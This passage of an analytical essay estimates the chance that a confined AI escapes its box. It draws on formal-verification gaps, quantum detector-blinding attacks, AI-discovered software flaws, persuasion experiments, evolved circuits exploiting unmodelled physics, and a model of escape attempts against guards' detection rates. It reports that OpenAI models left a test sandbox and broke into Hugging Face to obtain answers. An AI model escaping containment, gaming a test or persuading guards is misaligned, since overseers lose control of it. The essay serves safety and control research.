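In February 2026, a public argument began over how far people could rely on the specifications behind libcrux, a cryptographic library that the messaging service Signal uses. Cryspen, the company that developed libcrux, moved its cryptographic engineering to a spin-off in June (Cryspen, *Announcing CE Labs*, 2026).

Nadim Kobeissi of the firm Symbolic Software published several vulnerabilities in libcrux and related libraries. Bhargavan (2026) replied for the developers in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that verified libraries can still have bugs, and that the ones Kobeissi reported were in unverified code. One was in a fallback routine that Bhargavan had written himself for processors older than the ones he tested on. He wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code.

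Bhargavan also described the record of HACL\*, an older library that supplies code to Firefox and Linux. Its developers verified 245,000 lines of source code. In nine years of use, they twice found mistakes in the specifications, while users more often found bugs in 1,800 lines of unverified supporting code.

Kobeissi then looked for errors in the verified part. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* describes two mistakes in the specification of ML-KEM, the encryption standard, and one false statement in a proof. The first mistake concerns a step that should multiply a number x by 3,329, divide by 2ᵈ and round to the nearest whole number. With whole-number arithmetic, this means adding half the divisor before dividing and rounding down:

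(3,329x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ

The specification added 1,664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. The constant 1,664 is correct for the opposite step, which divides by 3,329. If d is 1 and x is 0, the specification gives 832 instead of 0.

The running code used the correct formula, so an attempt to prove that it met this specification should have failed. Kobeissi reports that no one attempted the proof, because the build settings made the proof tool accept the relevant parts without checking them. The tool also accepted the false statement that numbers between 0 and 4,095 always fit into a single bit, for the same reason. The project's status table listed the file containing that statement as fully verified.

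Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) reports a specification of multiplication that computes x · x instead of x · y, and two bugs in running code that nobody had verified. One of the two bugs was in a security check on digital signatures, which could never reject anything because somebody had doubled a limit. The developers fixed both bugs in March and credited the discoverer. By June, Kobeissi had counted thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs (*Verification Theatre*, 2026). One of the nine had caused decryption failures in Signal.

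The two sides disagree partly about what "verified code" means. Kobeissi accepts that the running code doesn't contain the mistakes he found in the specifications, so Bhargavan's statement can be true of the programs people use, but it isn't true of the specifications and proofs that are supposed to justify trusting them. The developers had also warned users, in the documentation for Cryspen's *libcrux 0.0.3*, that the library is a pre-release and that nobody has verified the compiled programs against side channels. But marking a proof as complete in a table gives no assurance if nobody has run the check, and Kobeissi's criticism on this point is hard to answer.

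This kind of failure is easy to prevent by running every proof automatically whenever the code changes. Kobeissi found the same types of gap in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but says the two projects differ in how well they document such gaps and whether they run their proofs. The developers of mlkem-native, another verified version of ML-KEM, describe their argument in five steps. The first and last steps, which connect the mathematics to a real computer and to what users want, are informal, so running the proofs more often can't check them.

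### An unbreakable key and a bright light

Quantum key distribution comes closer than any of these systems to the defence optimists want. It lets two people agree on a secret key, and its security proof holds against an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power.

In a common version of quantum key distribution, the sender encodes each bit in a single photon, choosing at random between two encodings. The receiver chooses at random between two measurements, one suited to each encoding. Afterwards they announce their choices, but not the bits, and keep only the bits for which the choices matched. An eavesdropper who measures the photons will often choose the wrong measurement and disturb them, which causes errors that the sender and receiver can detect by comparing a sample of their bits.

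*Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination* (2010) reports that researchers took complete control of the detectors in two commercial systems. They shone bright light into the detectors, which then stopped responding to single photons and clicked only when a pulse was stronger than a threshold. An eavesdropper can use this to copy the key. She measures each photon, then sends the receiver a pulse a little above the threshold that encodes her result. All the light reaches one detector, which clicks, if the receiver chooses the same measurement as she did; otherwise the light divides equally between two detectors and neither clicks. The receiver therefore records only bits the eavesdropper already knows, and comparing a sample with the sender's bits reveals no errors.

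The security proof was mathematically correct, but it assumed detectors that respond to single photons, and the real detectors could be made to behave differently. The eavesdropper needed almost no computing power.

One countermeasure was an alarm that monitors the electric current in the detector. It was designed for one known attack, which uses steady bright light and raises the current. *Hacking single-photon avalanche detector in quantum key distribution via pulse illumination* (2020) describes how short, bright pulses can blind the detector intermittently without setting off the alarm, though they cause some errors in the key.

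### Trusting the score instead of the device

Device-independent key distribution removes the assumption about detectors. The two users test their devices with a game. In each round, each user gives their own device a random bit, 0 or 1, and the device returns a bit. The devices win the round if they return different bits when both inputs are 1, or the same bit for any other inputs.

Devices that follow a plan fixed in advance can win for at most three of the four combinations of inputs, or 75% of the time. If a plan wins for the three combinations that require equal answers, each device must give the same answer to 0 and to 1. The devices then also agree when both inputs are 1, so they lose for that combination. Devices that share entangled particles, whose behaviour is linked in a way that no such plan can reproduce, can win about 85% of the time.

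A score well above 75% therefore shows that nobody fixed all the answers in advance. Even without knowing how the devices work, the users can then calculate how much an eavesdropper could know. Blinded detectors that only repeat an eavesdropper's choices can't beat 75%, provided the users also count the rounds in which a detector fails to click.

*An asymmetric atom-photon architecture for device-independent quantum key distribution over 25 km* (2026) still assumes that the random inputs are independent of the devices and that there is no unauthorised signalling. A device that secretly broadcast its answers could win 85% of its rounds and still give away the entire key. The method needs no other assumptions about the device, but the main question for a boxed AI is whether anything inside can send an unauthorised signal, and the method assumes that nothing can.

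Device-independent quantum key distribution is also slow. *Device-independent quantum key distribution over 100 km with single atoms* (2026) reports an experiment over 11 km of fibre that ran for 624 hours and prepared 1.2 million pairs of entangled atoms. At the estimated 0.112 secure bits per pair, this comes to about 134,000 bits, or one every 17 seconds. The researchers measured usable rates up to 100 km, but those figures assume an experiment that runs indefinitely.

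### How close to one?

Nobody in these searches found a wrong result from software with a machine-checked proof that it met a correct specification. A sound proof guarantees this in theory, and the searches suggest that it also holds well in practice. If c depended only on mistakes inside the verified part, a careful proof could bring it very close to one.

The failures occurred where the proofs left something out or relied on an assumption. Some of these gaps were on a published list. seL4's developers state that they don't model timing, and Lean's users know that they rely on its runtime. Defenders can use such a list to decide where to look, but so can attackers. The gap in quantum key systems was less obvious. Their designers modelled an idealised detector, and nobody had considered how a real one would respond to bright light.

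The lists of assumptions can shrink. On some processors, seL4 no longer relies on the compiler, and the device-independent method no longer relies on detectors. These changes work better than the alarm on the detector current because they also protect against undiscovered flaws. But they take a long time. Sixteen years passed between the attack on the commercial detectors and the 11 km experiment. Work on time protection began by 2019 and was still unfinished in 2026.

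AI may speed this up by writing more of the proofs. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that built verified programs for checking other programs' results. The agents wrote two checkers for each format, so that an error in one would show up as a disagreement. But no human had read the code that converts each input file into a form the checkers can use, and the two checkers could share a mistake in their specifications. The developers conclude that their approach changes where trust is needed but doesn't eliminate the need for it.

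*After Cheap Discovery* (2026) points out that if designers draw the boundary between trusted and untrusted parts in the wrong place, a proof will confirm the wrong boundary. It also warns that an organisation under pressure to release a product may weaken the specification until the proof succeeds, and recommends reviewing changes to the specification as carefully as changes to the code.

A rough calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how much a shorter list of assumptions helps. Suppose a box relies on seven assumptions, and each has at most a 1% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is then at most 7%, so c is at least 93%. If engineers prove three of them, c rises to at least 96%. These figures leave out unwritten assumptions. In 2009, for example, a list for a quantum key system could have had seven well-tested entries and still lacked an assumption about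 bright light.

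## How many moves remain undiscovered?

A gap in the defenders' model, such as the missing assumption about bright light, does harm only if it hides a winning move. In the formula for the box, h is the chance that the gap hides one. Defenders can't measure h directly, because it depends on moves they haven't found, but they can look at how often people still find new moves in systems that experts have studied for years. Such discoveries are far better recorded in software than in physics or human psychology.

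### What a bug gives the attacker

Overlooking one bug can mean overlooking a great many moves. Security researchers explain this with the idea of a "weird machine", a hidden machine inside a target that attackers find and program with carefully chosen inputs. Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces the term to a talk about such attackers. Dullien gave it an exact definition in 2017 in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*.

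Dullien begins with the machine the programmer meant to build, in which each input causes a move from one state to another. The actual program simulates this machine on an ordinary computer, whose memory can hold vastly more arrangements of data than the intended machine has states. Some of these arrangements correspond to intended states, and some occur briefly during transitions between them. Dullien calls all the rest weird states.

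After a bug puts the computer into a weird state, the program may keep applying its usual operations to data that makes no sense in the intended design. Each further input then works like an instruction in a programming language that nobody designed, and the attacker can write programs in it by choosing the order of the inputs. An exploit is such a program that breaks one of the system's security rules. Nobody knows in advance how many states the resulting weird machine can reach or how much it can compute.

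This makes it hard to show that even a known bug is harmless. Dullien describes bugs, including ones in the mail program Sendmail and the Apache web server, that attackers could exploit even though much of the profession was convinced they couldn't.

But a careful design can leave the weird machine with almost no power. Dullien describes a small server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each under a 32-bit password, and releases a secret only to someone who sends its password. An attacker who sends n messages should have a chance of at most n/2³² of getting a secret stored under a random password. Dullien then lets the attacker flip any one bit of the server's main memory, once, at any time.

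One version of the server keeps its data in linked lists, in which each entry also records where to find the next one. The attacker can steal the secret from this version. The other version keeps passwords and secrets in a plain table, and there the changed bit is worth no more than 10,000 extra messages. The attacker's chance is therefore at most

(n + 10,000)/2³²

which is less than three in a million for 1,000 messages. The two versions do the same job, but the plain table contains no locations to corrupt. Most changes to it only produce a state that the attacker could have reached with ordinary messages, and Dullien's proof deals separately with the few that don't.

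The value of h depends heavily on how the system was built. For a small enough program, defenders can sometimes prove that an entire class of errors is useless to an attacker. But most boxes would run on operating systems with millions of lines of code, and nobody has such a proof for those.

### What AI found in heavily tested code

The web browser Firefox contains something close to a box. It runs each website in a separate sandbox in case an attacker already controls the code inside. Its maker, Mozilla, has tested it for decades with fuzzers, outside researchers and an internal team of attackers.

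In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, a number equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found 271 more, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The bugs it describes include one that was 15 years old, another that was 20, and several that would have let code escape from the sandbox.

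Linux also had an old flaw, Copy Fail, which Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori found with the company's AI tool. Theori made it public in April 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel Discovered by AI-Equipped Security Researcher* (2026) dates it to a 2017 change meant to speed up encryption. The flaw let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it, and it affected every version of Linux that distributors had shipped since the change. It also put containers, a common way of isolating programs on a shared computer, at risk. So for nine years, a box could have had a usable exit in its operating system even while its defenders followed good practice.

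OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, found 81 unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox after Mozilla had already checked the code with several generations of AI. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) adds that agents using this and other OpenAI models combined flaws to break out of isolated virtual machines in controlled tests. GPT-6 Cyber also wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had written exploits for 166 with the same research tool, according to Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*. It also reports that in July two OpenAI models left the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to get the answers.

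These counts overstate the number of winning moves. Most single flaws in Firefox aren't enough to take over a computer, because an attacker has to get through several layers of protection. Mozilla also rates bugs as serious without checking whether anyone could exploit them. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports that the security firm VulnCheck traced 1,061 published vulnerabilities from the first half of 2026 to AI-assisted discovery. VulnCheck could confirm attacks using only 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for vulnerabilities in general.

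The 1.3% is less reassuring for a box than it looks, because it covers only the flaws that criminals and spies chose to use, and they have thousands of flaws and millions of targets to choose from. A boxed AI has one target and might spend all its effort on a flaw that nobody else would find worth exploiting. The figure is therefore better evidence of present attackers' habits than of h.

### Could the flaws run out?

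Mozilla is hopeful after the discovery of many bugs in its own software. It argues that the number of flaws is finite and that defenders are finally getting the means to find them all.

Mozilla argues that attackers have long had the advantage because they needed only one flaw and could spend months of expert work looking for it, while defenders had to cover all of the code with tools that missed much of what an expert could see. If AI makes every flaw that a person could find easy to find, defenders can find them before attackers do. Mozilla reports that it has found no category of flaw that people can find and Mythos Preview can't. It has also seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. It expects flaws to remain within human reach because people designed Firefox in modules so that other people could reason about it. In a footnote, it accepts that the argument would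 weaken if AI-written code became too complex for people to understand.

The second observation bears on Yudkowsky's idea of strong uncontainability, which means winning by strategies we wouldn't recognise as winning even if we saw them. So far, AI has won in software by strategies that engineers recognise at once. In May, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, likewise said that AI tools were finding new examples of known kinds of flaw but no new kinds, according to @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開 性能をどう評価？* (2026). This evidence concerns the models of 2026 and may not hold for a superintelligence, but it is the only direct evidence anyone has.

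The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the non-profit behind the certificate service Let's Encrypt, also treats the flaws as finite. In ISRG's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), Josh Aas doubts that human researchers would now do better than AI at reducing the flaws in a piece of software. He guesses that well-funded projects might remove as much as 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026. In theory, each fix leaves one fewer flaw, so the number could reach zero. But Aas adds that the developers probably couldn't know when it had, and that any later change, including a fix, might introduce a new flaw.

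Defenders can't certify a program until every flaw is gone, and even a high rate of removal doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a program has 500 flaws and defenders use three generations of AI tools, each with a 90% chance of finding any flaw that remains. On average, 50 flaws survive the first tool, five the second and half a flaw the third, which leaves a 39% chance that at least one remains. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that a flaw one tool missed is no harder than average for the next to find, and that nobody changes the code in the meantime.

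### The evidence from late 2026

Stenberg proposed a way to tell whether the supply is running low in *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026). If the tools can find almost everything, the old flaws should soon be gone, and developers should be fixing only the ones they introduced recently. curl is a good place to apply the test. It is one of the most closely examined programs in the world, its maintainers decide publicly which reports are real, and several AI companies searched it in turn during 2026:

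| Date | Search or release | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Mythos Preview | 5 vulnerabilities reported, 1 confirmed |
| 24 August | Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security | Nothing further found |
| Late August | AISLE, a security company | 29 findings reported, 28 valid |
| 14 October | New version of curl | 24 vulnerabilities fixed, 18 of them found by AISLE |
| November | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 45 vulnerabilities reported, 5 confirmed |

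One week in August, just after two of the strongest AI systems had found no further flaws in curl, a system built by Fort's company found six (Fort, 2026, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*). All were of low severity, and curl's maintainers confirmed them within days. Fort was advertising a product, but the maintainers judged the flaws, and Stenberg had published the earlier result before AISLE began. Defenders who had taken that result as a sign that h was close to zero would have been wrong the next day.

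AISLE (2026) also lists, among the bugs it found in curl, an authentication flaw that had been there for 25 years.

Some signs suggest that the remaining flaws are less dangerous. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, said in October that new findings tended to be less serious and that the wave of reports would probably slow eventually, though he expected the load to grow first. All five flaws confirmed in November were of low severity. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, classed another 36 of the 45 reports as ordinary bugs with no effect on security. But the maintainers had also raised their standard for calling something a vulnerability, which accounts for part of the change. Serious flaws can also still turn up late, and Stenberg brought the October release forward because of one (*Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, 2026).

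The number of reports had not fallen. In June, Stenberg had 18 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for a release and saw no reason to expect a slowdown. In late October, reports were arriving at about ten a day, and he had 13 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting only ten days after the last release. The volume of reports partly reflects the number of people searching, many of whom run the same tools and report the same things.

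In a similar case, Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them of high severity. Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026) warns against comparing this total with those of earlier versions, because Mozilla used to group many bugs under one entry and now lists each separately. But Mozilla's own team was still finding flaws that allowed an escape from the sandbox more than eight months after it began searching with AI. It found 12 of the 13 fixed in this version.

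By late 2026, the flaws may have been getting milder, at least in curl, but nobody could show that they were running out. Mozilla can use the newest models against attackers who have, at best, the same ones. Defenders of a box for a new and more capable AI are in a harder position because they have to rely on audits by its predecessors, and such audits miss flaws like the 81 that GPT-6 Cyber found in Firefox.

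Removing a whole class of moves works better than hunting for them one at a time. Researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by altering shared templates in the browser's more privileged part. Mozilla made the templates unchangeable by default, and later saw in its logs that AI models had repeatedly tried this route and failed. ISRG recommends safer programming languages for the same reason. It also mentions a few rare projects in which AI finds little, and these have well-chosen technology and a narrow purpose, as a box should.

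### Complete laws and unknown consequences

Software runs on physical machines, and Omohundro's hope of proving things about physical devices depends on how well people understand physics. He thinks they understand it well enough. In an online discussion of his proposals, he cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and Einstein's general relativity together describe everything in ordinary human experience. By Omohundro's account, these theories hold away from black holes, neutron stars and the early universe, at energies below about 10¹¹ electronvolts. A chemical bond involves less than ten electronvolts, so nothing in a computer comes near the limit. Omohundro expects people to write engineers' models of fluids, materials and circuits in languages like Lean and connect them to the basic laws.

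One critic offered to bet at high odds that some common experience would turn out to depend on physics nobody yet understands, but conceded that the bet would be hard to settle. His second, stronger objection was that even if the known laws of physics are complete, nobody derives the behaviour of ordinary things from them. Engineers use one set of approximations for optical fibre, another for friction and another for semiconductors. They take many of the numbers from experiments, and they overbuild their devices to suppress effects they can't model. Someone who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen water freeze would have no idea what kinds of ice water forms under pressure.

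Another participant defended Omohundro on the narrower point. He argued that physicists know what each approximation leaves out and why they can ignore it. For example, they leave out the gravity between molecules when calculating the freezing point of water because they know it is far too weak to matter. He thought the Standard Model would give the right freezing point on an impossibly powerful computer. But he said real computers could simulate only about two of the particles in an atomic nucleus from first principles, and a single oxygen nucleus has 16. He added that the critic was probably right about formal verification.

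The two sides were largely answering different questions. For a box, whether known physics allows moves nobody has found matters more than whether there are new laws to discover. People know all the rules of chess but still don't know whether perfect play from the opening position leads to a win or a draw. Similarly, the physical surprises described so far, including programs that signal through a cache, the light that blinded the quantum detectors and the wind that twisted the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, all obeyed known physics. A defender who accepts everything Carroll says can rule out exits that need new physics, but could still miss one that depends on something as ordinary as a loose cable.

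Known laws firmly rule out some moves. Yudkowsky accepts, for example, that ordinary reagents cannot turn lead into gold. Chemistry rearranges electrons, at a few electronvolts each, while changing one element into another means altering the nucleus, which typically takes millions, so nobody has to list the possible reactions to be sure that none will work. For an AI in a sandbox, Yudkowsky asks whether defenders could reduce its remaining effects on the world to a set "too small and flat to contain interesting options".

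Exclusions like the one about gold work best for large effects. Because energy is conserved, a computer drawing 300 watts can't radiate more than that for long, so it won't melt the walls. But a message can get out on a tiny fraction of a watt. To exclude messages, defenders have to measure the actual building and establish a limit on how much signal passes through its walls compared with the background noise.

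### How far can AI persuade people?

People who read what the AI writes are part of the system too. Barak and Edelman doubted that intelligence gives much power over other people, but Yudkowsky counts human psychology among the domains most likely to contain surprises. In experiments published in 2025, AI was somewhat more persuasive than ordinary people.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate social and political questions online with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political leaning, the odds that the opponent ended up agreeing more were 81% higher than in debates between two people. Without those facts, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human.

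The people in that experiment had little reason to try hard. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which human persuaders were paid if they succeeded in steering a quiz taker towards a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. Quiz takers chose that answer about 68% of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for it, and 60% of the time when a paid human did. Claude was more persuasive for both true and false answers, even though quiz takers earned money for being right.

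Neither result suggests that the models' persuasion is irresistible. Eight percentage points is a modest lead, and choosing a quiz answer is a much less serious act than breaking a rule one has sworn to keep. But both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and persuasiveness depends on more than model size. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate.

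These experiments can't set an upper limit on persuasion, because they measure the average effect of particular models on volunteers who talk to them briefly. A box needs to withstand the most effective message that any AI could write to the most susceptible guard. Psychologists know of no law that limits how effective that message could be, whereas chemists know that chemical reactions can't turn other elements into gold, because reactions leave nuclei unchanged.

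Defenders can limit persuasion only by restricting what the AI can send and what its readers can do. An AI limited to twenty yes-or-no answers has little room to argue, and a guard who has no means of connecting the computer to a network can't do so even if persuaded. Neither measure makes the guard harder to persuade. If the AI can write a thousand words of advice, its readers can still carry the advice out of the building and act on it, so the defenders have to estimate h for everything those readers might do.

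## Can the attacker find a hidden move without practice?

The AI in the box doesn't have a complete list of moves either, which is the optimists' best reply to Yudkowsky. Even if the defenders have forgotten the maintenance cable, the AI has never seen the building. To get a message out, it has to discover that the cable exists and work out what signal to send along it, and it may have to succeed at the first attempt. In the formula for the box, f is the chance that it does all this.

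Most of the successful attackers so far had practice. Leela's odds bots trained against human-like play, and the AI systems that found flaws in Firefox could run the browser as often as needed. A boxed AI may have to rely much more on reasoning.

### Twelve bounces

Jeffrey Heninger argues that nobody, however intelligent, can predict a chaotic system far ahead, because small uncertainties in it grow exponentially. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) works through the example of a ball bouncing between three round disks set in a triangle on a frictionless table. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gaps between them are L = 5 cm wide.

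Picture two possible paths for the ball, parallel and a tiny distance δ₀ apart. They meet the first disk at slightly different points, where its surface faces in slightly different directions. The directions differ by an angle of at least δ₀/R, and reflection doubles this, so the paths separate at an angle of at least 2δ₀/R. By the time they have crossed the gap, the distance between them is at least

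δ₁ = (2L/R) · δ₀ = 5δ₀

Each further bounce multiplies the distance by at least 5, which gives at least 5ᴺ · δ₀ after N bounces. If the player places the ball to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the uncertainty after 12 bounces is at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the player can't tell whether the ball will hit the next one. Better instruments can't remove this uncertainty, because by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain. Even before that limit, greater precision helps little. A launch accurate to a tenth of a millimetre becomes unpredictable after three or four bounces, and making it a million times more accurate adds only eight or nine.

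The calculation is sound, but it lowers f only for exits that depend on a long chain of chaotic events. AI Impacts, the research group that published the calculation, points out that people can often still predict the statistics of a chaotic system. Computers are also designed to prevent this growth of errors. A logic gate pushes a slightly low voltage back to its proper level, so an AI exploiting a software bug can plan millions of steps ahead. Heninger observes that professional pinball players avoid the disks by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming for a ramp that returns it to them. An attacker can similarly choose predictable exits.

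### Steering without predicting

The essay *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that if chaos prevented effective planning, people couldn't plan effectively either, but they do. To show that chaos would stop a superintelligence, someone would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularity in the world.

The essay also points out that people can control systems they can't predict. A double pendulum, one rod hinged to the end of another, swings chaotically, but a high-frequency vibration can force it into a stable upright position without anyone having to predict how it swings.

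This is a good answer to the general claim that chaos limits what intelligence can do. But steering a chaotic system takes equipment. Somebody has to attach a motor to the pendulum, and a pinball player needs to see the ball and move the flippers. A boxed AI with no sensors or controls can't steer anything outside the box.

Chaos in the brain may make it impossible to predict what a guard will think next week, but an AI in a text conversation with the guard can read each reply and adjust its next message. Chaos helps defenders more if the AI can send only one message and never learns the result.

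### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky thinks people greatly underestimate how much a good reasoner can learn from very little data. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), stars begin to flicker in a code aimed at Earth, where the average IQ is 140. The first message is a picture of 4,194,304 bits, and another follows every ten years. By the third, scientists have a good partial theory of physics in the world the pictures show. The senders turn out to be slow and not very bright, and our universe is probably a simulation on one of their computers. Humanity persuades them to grant internet access, then secretly builds nanomachines in their world. This takes three of the senders' days, or half a billion years for the people in the simulation.

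Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame. He accepts that data limits what anyone can learn, since each new bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. But at that rate n bits could single out one hypothesis among 2ⁿ, so a picture of four million bits could single out one among more hypotheses than anyone could ever write down.

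The chess experimenter titotal, who is also a computational physicist, tested the claim and objects in *could a superintelligence deduce* that successive frames contain mostly the same information. After 20 frames of a falling apple, the 21st adds almost nothing.

The attraction between two apples is also far too small to see. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on each with about 0.02 newtons. In ten seconds, their attraction would move each apple about a billionth of a metre. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error.) On the webcam, the apples fall side by side with no visible movement towards each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. To keep that idea, the AI has to suppose that an object out of view is about 10²⁵ times as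 heavy as anything it can see. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two objects in a laboratory, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball and a specially built balance shielded from draughts.

However, Yudkowsky claims only that the AI would consider the theory, which is more plausible. One of titotal's rival explanations for the falling apple is that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* recounts that Einstein started towards general relativity with a similar thought. He imagined a physicist in an accelerating lift and concluded that nobody inside could tell acceleration from gravity. He had almost no anomalous data to work from, only a small shift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory didn't explain, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet.

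Thinking of a theory is different from knowing that it is true. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) stresses that general relativity gained acceptance by passing tests. It gave the correct shift for Mercury, 43 arcseconds per century, with nothing adjusted to fit. It also predicted how far the Sun would bend starlight, which astronomers checked during an eclipse in 1919. Similarly, a boxed AI might think of a forgotten cable and many other possible exits, but it cannot learn by thought alone which of them exist in its building.

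The attacker's data may also be false. titotal's pictures of an apple and some grass were generated by computer programs that contained neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity. Defenders could similarly give an AI false data about the outside world.

Even the people in *That Alien Message* need more than thought to escape. They avoid probing the simulation for bugs, in case they shut themselves down. Instead they talk to the senders, study their psychology and read their physics papers, "learning far more from their experiments than they had". Defenders can deny an AI conversation and internet access, but an AI trained on human writing has already learned from physics papers before anyone isolates it.

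### A radio nobody designed

Trial and error can find moves the designers left out, even with no thought behind it. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, had a computer search for a circuit on a reconfigurable chip. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using 100 logic cells, with no clock and no other components. Many people thought this was impossible, because the cells react about 100,000 times faster than the tones vary. A string of 1,800 bits determined how the cells worked and how they were connected. The search went as follows:

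1. The computer generated 50 random strings and loaded each onto the chip in turn.
2. It fed each circuit ten half-second bursts of tone and scored how much the average output differed between the two tones.
3. It kept the best string and made 49 new ones by combining and slightly altering the more successful ones. Then it tested the new set.

None of the first 50 circuits could do the task at all. After about 4,100 rounds, or roughly 200,000 trials, the best one did it without visible error. The full 5,000 rounds took two to three weeks, with 250,000 trials of five seconds each.

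Thompson then froze cells at fixed values to find out which ones mattered. Some had no connected path to the output, so a diagram of the chip's logic would show them having no effect on the result, yet freezing them made the circuit work less well. He suspected that they acted through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling with their neighbours.

Another search produced a radio by accident. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), Bird and Layzell searched for a circuit that would oscillate 25,000 times a second without capacitors. They used ten transistors on a board with about 1,500 switches, according to *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003). Ten of their 20 runs succeeded, but they don't say how many circuits they tried in each run. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily, because they amplified radio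 signals from nearby computers, using the board's printed tracks as an aerial. Some of the real oscillators stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

These experiments show that ordinary hardware can contain usable effects that nobody has modelled, which is evidence about h as well as f. They also show that thought may be a poor substitute for trials. Bird and Layzell simulated a circuit with all the stray capacitance they expected it to have, and the simulation didn't oscillate. Even with the working circuit in front of them, they couldn't explain exactly how it worked.

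Both searches depended on detailed feedback. Thompson's earlier attempts, which scored only whether the output was above or below a threshold, failed. Layzell's preliminary runs rewarded only proper oscillation and also failed, so he began rewarding any strong output, even noise. A graded score lets a search build on a circuit that is slightly less bad than the others. With an all-or-nothing score, 250,000 guesses among 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible strings will almost certainly find nothing unless good strings are very common.

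An AI trying to send a message usually can't tell whether it is getting closer, because it can't measure what arrives outside the walls unless somebody answers. By contrast, the accidental radio received signals, so the computer running the search could measure how well it was doing.

An intelligent attacker would need fewer trials than a blind search, since it knows from textbooks that a long wire can act as an aerial, but it is hard to say how many fewer. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes simulated worlds with invented laws, each with about five rules, which AI models tried to discover by experiment. The models had up to 24 hours per attempt, and ARIA counted the best of three attempts. GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the invented chemistry. In physics, genetics and ecology, neither it nor Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three. Scores had risen sharply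 in the previous six months, and newer models would probably do better. But all these models could experiment freely, with no penalty for a wrong guess.

### When failures have a price

Confinement can make failures expensive. Suppose each escape attempt succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the guards notice with probability d and shut the AI down for good. If they don't notice, it tries again. Only a success or a noticed failure ends the process, so an AI with unlimited attempts that learns nothing from its failures eventually escapes with probability

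f = p / (p + (1−p)·d)

With an invented value of one in a thousand for p, the results are:

| Chance that the guards notice a failure | Chance of eventual escape |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0% | 100% |

Limiting the number of attempts helps even if the guards notice nothing. With 20 attempts, the chance of escape is at most 2%. If the AI learns from its failures, p rises and all these figures are too low. But learning by trial and error can take many failures. Thompson's run took 250,000 trials. To have an even chance of failing that many times unnoticed, the AI would need d to be below about one in 360,000.

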